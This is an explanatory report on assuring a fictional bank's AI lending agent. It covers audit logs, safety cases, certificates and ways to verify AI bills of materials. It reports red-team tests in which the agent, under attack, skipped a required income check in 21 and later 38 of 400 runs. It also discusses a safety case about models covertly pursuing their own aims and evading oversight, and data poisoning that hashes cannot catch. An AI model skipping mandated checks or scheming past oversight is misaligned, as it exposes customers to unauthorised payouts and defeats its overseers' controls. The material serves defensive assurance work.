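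Even with access to the other firm's log, the bank might struggle to match the entries in the two logs. The firm uses its own run identifiers, and its clock may differ by a few seconds, which is enough to confuse requests made at about the same time. The firm's log might also show only that a request came from the bank's account, not that the applicant had authorized the bank to check her income.

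Nian and colleagues consider this an open problem. Aegis records the agent that made a call, but not the full chain of agents that led to it. They also have no method for several firms to reach a joint verdict when each can see only part of the record.

They do offer a partial way to recover lost information, by adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text each agent generates. An auditor with the right keys can use the pattern to work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, this method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, accuracy fell to 21% to 25%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The technique might help with a long report that several agents wrote together, but a reply consisting of one income figure is almost certainly too short for it.

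Ojewale and colleagues suggest a more practical approach for firms that can't share their full logs. The income-checking firm would give the bank a signed pointer to the relevant entry in its log, along with a few harmless details, such as the model version and hashes of the files. The bank would store the pointer with its own entry. If the applicant complained, an investigator could ask the firm for the original entry and check it against the pointer. This works only if the firm has kept the entry and agrees to show it.

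Someone therefore has to decide in advance who records what. In a sensible division, the agent's developer builds the logging system, which captures inputs, tool calls and their results, and where possible the plans the agent rejected and the documents that influenced it. The developer also gives users a way to see what the agent did for them. The deployer adapts the logging to its own use, protects the records and sets up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates them) keeps their logs consistent across organisations.

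The bank has all three jobs here, because it built the lending agent, uses it, and has it call the other firm's agent. The bank can create a run identifier and send it with every request, but it can't make the other firm record the identifier. Its contract with the firm should therefore require this, and state how long the firm must keep its entries and how quickly it must produce them after a complaint. If the firm passes some of the work to a third company's agent, the contract needs to cover that company's records too.

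## The safety-case view: records matter only as support for a current argument

By the end of October 2026, the fictional bank has an AI-SBOM, a red-team evidence pack and a decision log for its lending agent. A director could read all three and still not know whether the agent is safe enough to keep using, because none of them contains a conclusion. People who hold the safety-case view want someone to write that conclusion, explain how the records support it and state what would prove it wrong.

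In a safety case, the people responsible for a system set out step by step why it is safe enough for a stated use, and give evidence for each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare organisations now use them too.

Writing the argument also helps the bank judge its records. A 600-page test report is of little use if it supports no step of the argument, and the bank can see what to collect next by looking for steps with no record behind them. A reader who disagrees can point to the step that fails.

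### Claims, evidence and defeaters

According to UK AISI, showing that a system is safe requires a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. Safety-case authors usually divide a large claim into sub-claims that are easier to check.

It is easy to leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. Evidence that none of 400 attacks led to a payout supports the claim that applicants will rarely trick the agent only if the attacks resemble what applicants will try, and someone has to argue that they do. Feakins and colleagues found such an argument missing from a published template, where the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks rested directly on evidence.

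A safety case's main claim should be about an outcome. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) don't accept a main claim that a system merely follows a standard or went through the latest tests. They also expect a safety case to include the conditions under which its argument holds.

A defeater is a reason to doubt the argument. Some defeaters rebut a claim, as a single unauthorised payout would rebut the claim that there were none. Others undercut the support for it. If the payment ledger omitted weekend payouts, the claim might still be true, but the ledger would not show it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a method in which a finished case records the defeaters considered and how they were answered.

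Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out a framework for advanced AI on which UK AISI's researchers later built. The developer defines the whole system and the decision at stake, lists the outcomes to avoid, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into parts, and assesses the risk from each part alone and from the parts together. Clymer and colleagues were writing about catastrophes, but their four kinds of argument also fit a bank:

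- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the system could cause the harm, but measures around it prevent this.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the harm, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

The bank can't argue inability, because it gave the agent the power to pay out loans. Trustworthiness would be a weak argument, since the agent skipped the income check in 21 of 400 runs under attack. The payment system blocked all 21 payouts, so the bank's case has to rest mainly on control.

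Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI concentrate too much on the decision to deploy. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because test planes didn't crash. The criticism applies to the bank. If it had begun its safety case at the design stage, it would have asked why the agent could pay out loans before the payment system confirmed that an income check had been done. The bank discovered this weakness only in September.

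### An argument for the lending agent

The bank's main claim is that until 31 January 2027, lending agent 3.6.2 will make no more than one unauthorised payout in 5,000. A payout is unauthorised if it exceeds the agent's €2,000 limit without an officer's approval, or lacks a check that the lending policy requires. The agent pays out about 20,000 small loans a month, so the claim allows about four unauthorised payouts a month. If the limit holds, these would put at most about €8,000 a month at risk, which the board has accepted.

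The argument is that an unauthorised payout can happen only if the agent makes a mistake and the payment system also fails. Testers tried to cause an unauthorised payout and couldn't, and there were none in a month of real payouts.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent in use is the one the red team tested | The same hashes in the AI-SBOM, red-team pack and decision log | Runs in the log with a different hash |
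| 2. The payment system blocks unauthorised payouts | Red-team pack: it blocked all 21 payouts that lacked an income check | A way to pay that avoids the payment system's check, or a failed bureau query that the system treats as a completed check |
| 3. Applicants will rarely get past both the agent and the payment system | Red-team pack: no payouts in 400 attacks | A successful attack of a kind nobody tested, such as a photographed payslip |
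| 4. Real payouts have stayed within the rate | Decision log, matched with the payment ledger: no unauthorised payouts among 20,000 in October | Payouts missing from the ledger, or checks that took place after the money left |

The 400 attacks are far too few to establish a rate of one in 5,000. October's payouts can support that rate with 95% confidence but probably include few serious attacks, so the bank needs both kinds of evidence.

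This claim doesn't cover discrimination or wrongful refusals like the one on 14 March, and the bank would need separate arguments for those.

### Linking the three records

To support sub-claim 1, the bank's software writes and hashes a configuration file before each release. The file contains the list of tools, the payment rules, the agent's limits, and the hashes of the model and the system prompt. The bank puts the model hash and the configuration hash in the AI-SBOM and the red-team pack, and the agent logs both at the start of every run.

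A program can then compare the three records automatically. Suppose that on 9 November an engineer restores a server from an old backup, and 300 applications run with the prompt from version 3.6.0. The configuration hash logged for those runs does not match the expected one, so the program flags them as not covered by the red-team results. Sub-claim 1 fails for these applications, but sub-claim 2 still holds because the payment system checked their payouts as usual.

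The agent has to compute the hashes from the files it loads. If it copied a version number from a central settings page, it would log "3.6.2" for all 300 applications and nobody would notice the old prompt.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) similarly tell auditors to verify that developers sign model files, keep them under version control and validate them before deployment. They also tell auditors to verify that documentation describes what changed since the previous version.

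### When the base model changes

On 16 November, Harbour Labs releases an improved version of Harbour-8B, the base model. The bank fine-tunes it and builds agent 3.7.0. This changes the model hash and therefore the configuration hash, so the safety case for 3.6.2 doesn't cover the new agent.

Continuous assurance means updating evidence and conclusions when something like this happens, instead of waiting for the next audit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. The developer shows that it followed its change procedure, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, that measures from live use stay within limits declared in advance, and that someone approved the revised case.

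For the lending agent, the update has these effects:

- **Sub-claim 1 lapses.** The bank generates a new AI-SBOM and starts a new red-team pack.
- **Sub-claim 2 stands,** because the payment system hasn't changed. The bank confirms this by attempting a few payouts that the system should block.
- **Sub-claim 3 lapses.** The testers rerun the 400 attacks and the 200 honest applications, then look for new attacks, since a different model may have different weaknesses.
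- **Sub-claim 4 lapses for the new version.** October's payouts show how the old model behaved, so the count restarts at zero.

If the tests go well, the bank plans to try 3.7.0 on 10% of applications, with staff approving every payout, before letting it make payouts alone. It will watch these measures in the log:

| Measure | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unknown model or configuration hash | Any | Stop the servers involved |
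| Payouts in the ledger with no matching log entry | Any | Investigate the same day |
| Share of payouts the payment system blocks | Twice the rate for 3.6.2 | Return to 3.6.2 |
| Share of applications the agent approves | 3 percentage points above or below the share for 3.6.2 | Have a credit officer compare a sample of decisions |
| Unauthorised payouts, once the agent pays alone | One | Investigate the same day |
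| Unauthorised payouts in a month, at full volume | Three | Halt the agent |

The bank chose three for the last threshold because its claim allows four.

The duty risk manager can halt the agent at any hour without asking the lending department, and staff then take over its decisions. Only the model risk committee can restart it. Halting should be easier than restarting, because an unnecessary halt takes up some staff time, while restarting too early could put a faulty agent back in charge of payouts. Clymer and colleagues propose a similar power for auditors, who could revoke a system's certification if new evidence invalidates its safety case.

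They also limit each case to a "deployment window", after which the system needs reassessment. The bank's window closes on 31 January even if the agent stays the same, because attackers may have learned new methods by then.

Expiry dates matter more for hosted models, which the provider may change without notice. A bank that rented its model could run the same 200 test applications every night and retest the model if the results changed unusually. It could also set a much earlier expiry date for the safety case.

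A good safety case also includes a description of the behaviour that would invalidate it early. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind argued that the model lacked either the necessary stealth or sufficient awareness of its own situation. But situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, so the developer would be working to improve them. The reviewers concluded that the case should include an explanation of what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

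### Updating confidence from live data

Safety engineers have tried to express confidence in a safety case as a number that changes with the data. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits Denney and colleagues with the first proposal for such "dynamic safety cases". It also describes a later approach that starts with a prior probability and updates it using counts from the running system.

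The bank could do this for its payouts. Suppose it starts by expecting about one unauthorised payout in 10,000. It represents its uncertainty about the rate with a beta distribution, a standard choice, with parameters 1 and 9,999. It is then 86% confident that the true rate is below one in 5,000. Each unauthorised payout adds one to the first parameter, and each authorised payout adds one to the second. After 20,000 payouts in October, all authorised, the bank's confidence rises to 99.8%. Five unauthorised payouts among 20,000 in November would then lower it to 93%.

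That figure is too reassuring. Five in 20,000 is worse than the claimed rate, but the calculation gives October's clean record as much weight as November's failures. If something went wrong on 1 November, the monthly threshold would reveal it much sooner. The calculation also assumes the system stays the same, so after a model update the bank should return to its starting figure of 86%.

Live data can't replace evidence from design and testing. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that existing methods for autonomous systems generally deal with problems during operation but have only weak links to the checks developers made during design. In the bank's case, the numbered sub-claims provide that link, because each threshold in the log corresponds to a step in the argument.

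### Machine-readable evidence

Comparing all these records by hand every day would be impractical. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a set of formats that let software read which security controls a system should have, how it implements them and what assessors found.

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, is moving in the same direction. FedRAMP describes its older certification, Rev5, as a point-in-time assessment based mainly on paperwork. Teuscher (2025), who took part in the pilot of Rev5's successor, FedRAMP 20x, writes in the field report *Automating the RMF* that the older approach struggled to keep pace with cloud software.

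Under 20x, providers have to keep showing that their security works. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) include logging changes, testing them automatically, generating inventories when needed and checking configurations for drift. In the pilot rules, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required checks of computer systems at least every three or seven days, and of everything else every three months.

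FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a measure exists from evidence that it works. A provider might show an assessor a firewall's rules, then data on the traffic it blocked. Assessors have to examine the measures directly and can't rely on documents or screenshots. For the lending agent, the configuration file shows that the payment system has a rule against unchecked payouts, and the 21 blocked payouts show that the rule works.

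The rules on changes are a less suitable model for the bank. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a provider doesn't have to announce routine changes. It must report "adaptive" changes within 10 business days of finishing them, and "transformative" ones at least 30 business days before starting. Training on federal customers' data in a new way is transformative, but adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive if it doesn't expose the data to new services. A new base model could therefore be in use for two weeks before customers heard about it. That delay may be reasonable if the main worry is where data goes, but it would be too long for a lending agent whose decisions might change overnight.

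The contents of the notices are worth copying, though. Each one includes the reason for the change, an analysis of its impact, and the name and title of the person who approved it. Providers must publish the notices in both JSON and human-readable form, and keep 12 months of them available.

FedRAMP released the full rules for this system only in June 2026 and announced the first full certification at Class C, one of its four main levels, on 2 November. The audit firm Schellman reports that producing documents in JSON is the biggest bottleneck for most providers switching from Rev5. In the pilot, FedRAMP found that reviews went faster when providers used consistent formats and clearly defined what counted as a failed check. The bank's table of thresholds provides such a definition.

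### What certificates cover

A customer or regulator may ask for a certificate instead of a safety case. The table compares three common schemes with FedRAMP 20x. The best known are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and SOC 2, a type of report by an independent accounting firm. The third, AIUC-1, is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for agents.

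| Scheme | What the assessor confirms | What it leaves open for the lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has a management system for AI, with policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews | Whether this agent is safe enough |
| SOC 2 Type II | The organisation's controls over security, and sometimes privacy and other areas, worked throughout a past period | What has happened since, and whether the agent makes sound decisions |
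| AIUC-1 | An agent and the company behind it meet requirements on areas such as security, safety and reliability, partly through technical tests | Whether the tests cover the bank's own claim, rate and likely attackers |
| FedRAMP 20x | A cloud service meets federal security rules and keeps showing that it does | How a model running on the service behaves |

AIUC-1 is most similar to the red-team pack because it involves testing the agent itself. But a pass wouldn't show that the agent makes fewer than one unauthorised payout in 5,000 unless the tests measured that rate.

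Lee and colleagues describe how an organisation might turn a certificate into a safety argument. The organisation would claim that its system follows a framework, and that no system following the framework poses an unacceptable risk. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate helps support the first claim but provides no evidence for the second, which is much harder to defend.

Certificates can still support part of a safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that product tests are never enough for a system that could cause severe harm, and that aviation and nuclear power also require assurance about the organisation and its processes. The bank could use an ISO/IEC 42001 audit as evidence that staff follow its procedure for model updates. It should first read the certificate's scope, as the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to do, because the scope may exclude the systems where the model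 is trained and deployed.

### A one-page report for the board

Directors need enough information to decide whether the bank should keep using the agent, and on what terms. They won't read the logs of 1,200 test runs, and they don't need to. The bank's report for 1 December therefore ends with a decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that NIST's risk framework also calls for explicit go/no-go decisions that take performance and risk thresholds into account.

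| Item | Lending agent, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Until 31 January 2027, agent 3.6.2 will make no more than 1 unauthorised payout in 5,000. There were none among 40,000 in October and November. |
| Confidence | Model risk team: 90%. Independent challenger: 75%, because nobody has tested photographed payslips. |
| What changed | Harbour Labs updated the base model on 16 November. Agent 3.7.0 uses the new model but is not yet in service. |
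| Open findings | LA-09, medium severity: under attack, 3.7.0 skipped the income check in 38 of 400 runs, up from 21 for 3.6.2. The payment system blocked all 38 payouts. The head of lending technology has until 15 January to fix this. |
| Incidents | On 9 November, 300 applications ran with an old prompt. None led to an unauthorised payout. |
| Known gaps | Nobody has tested photographed payslips, other languages or hidden text in bank statements. The claim doesn't cover discrimination or wrongful refusals. |
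| Decision required | Try 3.7.0 on 10% of applications, with staff approving every payout, or keep 3.6.2 until the bank closes LA-09. Management recommends the trial. |

Software can fill in most of the figures from the three records and link each figure to its source. People have to write the claim, judge the confidence and frame the decision.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers show confidence to executives visually where possible, since many have limited technical knowledge. A simple green light would be a mistake here because, although neither version paid out a loan under attack, 3.7.0 skipped the check almost twice as often as 3.6.2. With 3.7.0, the bank would therefore depend more heavily on the payment system. Because directors have a duty to oversee the company's central risks, they should know this before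 they choose, and the minutes should record their reasons.

### Arguments written to reach a wanted conclusion

The bank wants to use its agent, and its own staff write the safety case. They could define "unauthorised" narrowly, leave out an awkward defeater or choose a convenient rate. October's payouts support a rate of one in 5,000 with 95% confidence, but not one in 10,000. A sceptical director should ask whether the bank chose the rate before or after seeing those payouts.

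Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a safety case that only rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues cite a similar criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development.

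One remedy is independent challenge, as in METR's review of Anthropic's risk report. In a review by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, six people each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. They found no definition of "severe harm" and couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also disputed an important premise, DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from this that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers countered that no stealth was involved when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, or when erroneous code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's loss falls below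 the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

The reviewers could find this weakness because DeepMind had published the premise. They called the case unusually explicit but were unsure whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment. If the company had published only its test results, outsiders would have had to guess at the reasoning.

Challengers can also write an argument for the opposite conclusion. Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing such an argument, which they call a "risk case", alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history doesn't show that using both would work badly. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote three "counter-cases" against DeepMind's argument, including one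 about the argument's reliance on human oversight, and recommend the method to other reviewers.

Another remedy is to state how confident the authors are. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this on a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, because the doubts add up. If the bank's four sub-claims were independent and all had to be true, the 90% confidence in its board report would require more than 97% confidence in each. That would be hard to justify for sub-claim 3, because so many kinds of attack are untested. The bank can reply that its sub-claims overlap, since the record of real payouts supports the main claim even if the attack tests missed something.

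These percentages are partly guesswork. In the DeepMind review, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues decided not to give point estimates for the strength of the evidence because the inputs were too subjective. The figures are still useful on the board's page because directors can ask why the challenger's confidence is 15 points lower.

A review like DeepMind's, which took about four person-months, is too slow for a bank that changes its agent every few weeks. The reviewers leave open whether a faster process is possible. The bank could commission a full outside review once a year and give an internal challenger a week with each major update. That person should report to the board's risk committee, because someone who works for the head of lending would be under the same pressure as the people who wrote the safety case.

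## Can an AI-SBOM be believed?

The bank's safety case depends on its AI-SBOM, because the hashes in it show that the agent in use is the one the red team tested. The bank computed those hashes itself and can recompute them for anyone who doubts them. It has weaker grounds for trusting the entries it copied from Harbour Labs and what other suppliers told it about the models in its chatbot and fraud checker.

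Supporters of AI-SBOMs disagree about how much an inventory should contain and whether a supplier's declaration is good enough evidence for the items listed.

### How long the list should be

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that the G7's list of elements can't serve as a minimum. Friedman previously led the US government's work on software inventories, so the criticism comes from a supporter of the idea.

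They object that the G7 calls its elements "not mandatory", whereas a minimum is what every inventory must contain. They also find some elements too open-ended. If a customer asked two companies for their "security controls", one might send a paragraph and the other a 200-page manual, and no program could compare the two. They also say the G7 agencies drew up the list without broad participation by the people who would have to use it.

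Their alternative starts with a full inventory of the system's ordinary software and adds these entries:

| Component | Core entries | Useful, but harder to standardise |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | Name, version, identifiers, hash or equivalent, licence, supplier, original developer, models it derives from, links to documentation | Its role in the system |
| Each dataset | Name, version or date, location, hash or equivalent, sensitivity, licence, supplier, creator, links to documentation | Original sources, datasets it derives from, country of origin, how people processed it |

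An author who lacks some of this information would record the gap as a "known unknown", much as CISA's rule requires. Friedman and Leiserson expect many gaps, because the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret. They would still keep the entries, hoping that suppliers will disclose more if the gaps are visible.

The core would have been enough for the search that followed the tampering with Harbour-8B. It also improves on the G7 list in one respect, by giving a model's lineage its own entry.

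The best argument for a longer list is that different readers need different information. For example, a reviewer looking into discrimination needs training details, but the core includes only a link to documentation. Some details are also impossible to recover once the people who trained the model have left. Since the G7's elements are voluntary, a small supplier can skip the ones that don't apply to it.

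*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory designed a long AI-SBOM with ten categories, from training to ethical considerations, and completed one for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that developers hadn't published. Many answers relied on publishers' statements that the team couldn't verify, and completing the form by hand took too much work to repeat at scale. The team concluded that being able to verify entries mattered more than having a complete list.

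This was one laboratory's experience, but it suggests that suppliers would mostly answer a long list with "unknown". The bank could reserve the longer list for models it trains itself, where it knows the answers, and ask suppliers only for the core items.

### Agree on the contents or require them first

Friedman and Leiserson describe two ways to get companies to produce AI-SBOMs. On the supply side, developers, customers, researchers and government agencies would agree on the minimum elements, as they did for ordinary software, and toolmakers would build tools to match. Without customers demanding AI-SBOMs, however, companies may see the work as an academic exercise and the discussions may drag on.

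Governments and large customers would create demand for AI-SBOMs by requiring them in contracts. If they set a fixed date before anyone has agreed on what an AI-SBOM should contain, each customer will ask for something different. Suppliers would have to present similar data in several ways, and might fight the requirement instead.

A milder rule would only require suppliers to know what is in their products and answer questions about it. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of software components without specifying the details. But customers never receive the inventory, so they have to trust that one exists and ask again whenever a new threat appears.

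The memo recommends pursuing both routes together. Its model legislation would give an official 540 days to finalise the minimum elements with a working group, then 180 days to get them into government contracts for AI systems, or about two years in total. The official would have to consider a list of 21 fields but could change it, which is wise because any list fixed in law today would soon be out of date.

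Contracts also give a supplier a reason to be honest. Friedman and Leiserson point out that if a customer finds a component that the inventory omits, the omission can itself be a breach of contract. A declaration can therefore be worth having even if the customer can't check it when it arrives. They add that customers can easily tell whether an inventory exists and is well formed. But a well-formed inventory may contain very little.

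### Full marks for an almost empty file

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. They used an OWASP tool that reads a model's public repository, writes an inventory in CycloneDX format and scores its completeness out of 100. The mean score was 54.31.

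The tool divides the fields into five categories. For each one, it multiplies the category's weight by the share of fields that have an entry. It then adds up the results and applies any penalty:

Score = (sum of weight × fields present ÷ total fields) × penalty factor

Two or three missing "critical" fields reduce the score by 10%, and four or more reduce it by 20%. Five or more missing "important" fields reduce it by a further 5%.

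The table works out the score for an inventory with the lowest share that Erfan and colleagues found in every category.

| Category | Weight | Share of fields present | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 71.5% | 14.3 |
| Model card | 30 | 6% | 1.8 |
| External references | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **49.1** |

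With the 5% penalty, the score is 46.6, which matches the lowest in the study. If the model card were empty, the inventory would still score about 45, only about nine points below the average model's score.

Every inventory had all the required fields, because the tool can fill them in without any information about the model. The four fields give the file's format, the format's version, the file's serial number and the file's own version.

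On average, only 19.51% of the model-card fields had an entry. About 39% of the inventories named a dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% included a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had a description of the model, but the description was more than placeholder text in only 211 of them, or 0.22%.

The tool probably caused some of the gaps. None of the inventories included the model's intended use, although model cards are meant to describe it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. The study therefore measures what this tool could find, which is less than what developers published.

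The score is also a poor guide to whether an inventory would help in an emergency. Erfan and colleagues report the availability of individual fields, but these don't include a hash of the weights or the name of the base model, which the bank needed most when it searched for Harbour-8B. A buyer that required a score of at least 60 would reward suppliers for entries such as links to research papers. It would do better to specify the five or six entries it considers essential.

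### What the linked documents add

A field in an AI-SBOM can be empty even when the developer has disclosed the information. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) gives the example of OLMo 2, an open model. The OWASP tool listed the model's technical paper but reported the energy used in training as missing, although that paper gives it as 131 megawatt-hours for the 7-billion-parameter version.

Xu and colleagues looked for this kind of information on 26 models that write code. They covered 20 topics, including consent from the people whose data developers used, energy consumption and workers' pay. For each document and topic, they used a language model to answer five increasingly demanding questions, from whether the document mentions the topic at all to whether it provides something a reader can verify. The score, from 0 to 5, was the number of consecutive "yes" answers.

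The mean score was 1.77 when the researchers used only model cards, and 2.82 when they also followed the cards' links to papers, dataset descriptions and code repositories. Most of the gain came from links that developers had entered in structured fields, which software can follow easily. About a third of the combinations of model and topic still had no evidence anywhere, and information about working conditions was especially rare.

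Following links also creates errors, because a linked document may describe something else:

- **Another size of the same model.** The 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 got full marks for disclosing emissions, but the paper's figures are for the two smaller versions.
- **A later model.** The repositories linked from two Qwen model cards now describe Qwen3, because someone renamed them.
- **Another release.** One page covers both StarCoder and StarCoder2, and the language model used a passage about StarCoder2's data as evidence for StarCoder.
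- **A different total.** Code Llama's model card gives emissions of 65.3 tonnes for training nine models, while its paper gives 228.55 tonnes for twelve.

These errors hardly changed the averages, but one of them could badly mislead a customer who cares about a single model. Xu and colleagues recommend that each link in an AI-SBOM specify which model and version the document describes. The bank could add the date it read the document and a hash of its contents, so that anyone checking the link later could tell whether the document had changed.

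A high score shows only that a developer disclosed something specific, which could still be false. To check it, a customer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the supplier's word.

### Signed training records

Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, propose a chain of signed records that connects a finished model to its data and code. If Harbour Labs used it, the process would look like this:

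1. Whoever supplies a dataset computes its hash and signs a record with the hash, source, licence and time of access.
2. Harbour Labs groups the datasets it plans to use and signs a record of the group.
3. It signs the training code, along with an inventory of the software the code depends on.
4. After training, it signs the weights and a configuration record that links them to the data and code.
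5. The bank recomputes the hashes of the files it receives, checks the signatures and follows the links back to the datasets.

If an intruder changed the weights of Harbour-8B after step 4, the bank would discover the change at step 5. Nathanson and colleagues tested a similar check on a compressed version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When they altered a single byte in one of the model's files, their system, AIRS, blocked it from loading. AIRS also blocked a file in a format that can run hidden code when a program opens it.

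But if the intruder poisoned a dataset before step 1, every hash would match and every signature would verify, because a hash identifies a poisoned model as exactly as a clean one. Safronov and colleagues list detecting data poisoning among TAIBOM's uses, but hashes can reveal it only if someone signed a clean copy first. They also caution that "trusted" in their system doesn't mean secure, because the system depends on dataset suppliers and signing authorities being honest. They have yet to work out how to withdraw signatures after someone finds a compromised component.

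For very large datasets, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing hashes of only a sample of the data. If a supplier signs a random 1% of a dataset's blocks and an attacker later alters five blocks, the sample will miss all five about 95% of the time. Sampling is therefore fine for detecting a corrupted download, but not for detecting an attacker who changes only a few blocks.

TAIBOM also doesn't prevent Harbour Labs from signing a record of training that never happened. AIBoMGen, the Ghent University prototype, has the training platform sign the record instead of the developer. Vandendriessche and colleagues designed the platform with dishonest model creators in mind and describe it as a neutral third party. The bank would then have to trust whoever runs the platform. If Harbour Labs ran its own copy, the bank would still have to trust Harbour Labs.

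### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area that even the owner of the computer can't read or alter. Erfan and colleagues mention three research systems that use such hardware to document AI models: Atlas, Laminator and AICert. In general, a hardware-backed training record works as follows:

1. The developer shows its training program to the public or an auditor, who computes the program's hash.
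2. The processor loads the program into the protected area and computes the hash again.
3. The program hashes the datasets, trains the model and hashes the resulting weights.
4. The processor signs all these hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
5. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hashes with the reviewed program and the weights it received.

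A valid record shows that this program turned these datasets into these weights, even if the developer is dishonest. The customer must still trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. The record doesn't show whether the data was safe, lawful or accurate. The developer must also choose to use the hardware before training starts, so the method can't help the bank with Harbour-8B or any other model that already exists.

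### Statistical tests of lineage

A customer can test an existing model's lineage without the developer's cooperation. The bank's fraud checker is a good candidate, because its supplier withheld the name of the base model. If the supplier lets customers send their own text and returns the model's reply, the bank could proceed like this:

1. It writes 1,000 unfinished sentences that have nothing to do with fraud.
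2. It asks the fraud checker, Harbour-8B and ten unrelated models of similar size for the next word.
3. It counts how often the fraud checker's answer matches each of the others.
4. It compares the match with Harbour-8B to the matches with the unrelated models.

Suppose the fraud checker agrees with Harbour-8B 70% of the time and with each of the others at most 55% of the time. With 1,000 sentences, sampling error would rarely shift either figure by more than about three percentage points, so the gap is real. Shared lineage is the most likely explanation, but the supplier may instead have trained a different model on Harbour-8B's answers, or both developers may have used much of the same data.

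Comparing the models' weights gives stronger evidence, if the bank can get them. Developers who train models from scratch normally start from different random numbers, so the finished weights shouldn't match. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so they still clearly resemble the base model's. But a supplier could hide the resemblance by rearranging the weights or training the model much further, so a negative result doesn't rule out that the fraud checker was built from the base model.

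AIRS records the base model that the developer declares but doesn't test this lineage, and Nathanson and colleagues acknowledge that such entries may rest on the publisher's word. It does include a statistical test for a related question, whether a model was trained on particular texts. The test measures the probability the model assigns to each text, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to texts they were trained on.

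In a trial with a sample of 30, this test scored 0.646 on contaminated material and 0.512 on a control, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers limited false alarms to 5%, it detected half of the contaminated cases. They recommend using the results to decide what to investigate, not whether to accept a model. The bank should treat a lineage test the same way. A positive result would justify asking the supplier a direct question, and perhaps suspending the fraud checker until the supplier answered.

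### The base model behind Composer 2

In March 2026, the coding company Cursor released its Composer 2 model. The abstract of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes "continued pretraining" followed by reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining implies that Cursor started from an existing model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation, and the company then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

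Cursor apparently had permission to use the model. Dataconomy reported that Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, conceded that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base" in the company's blog post.

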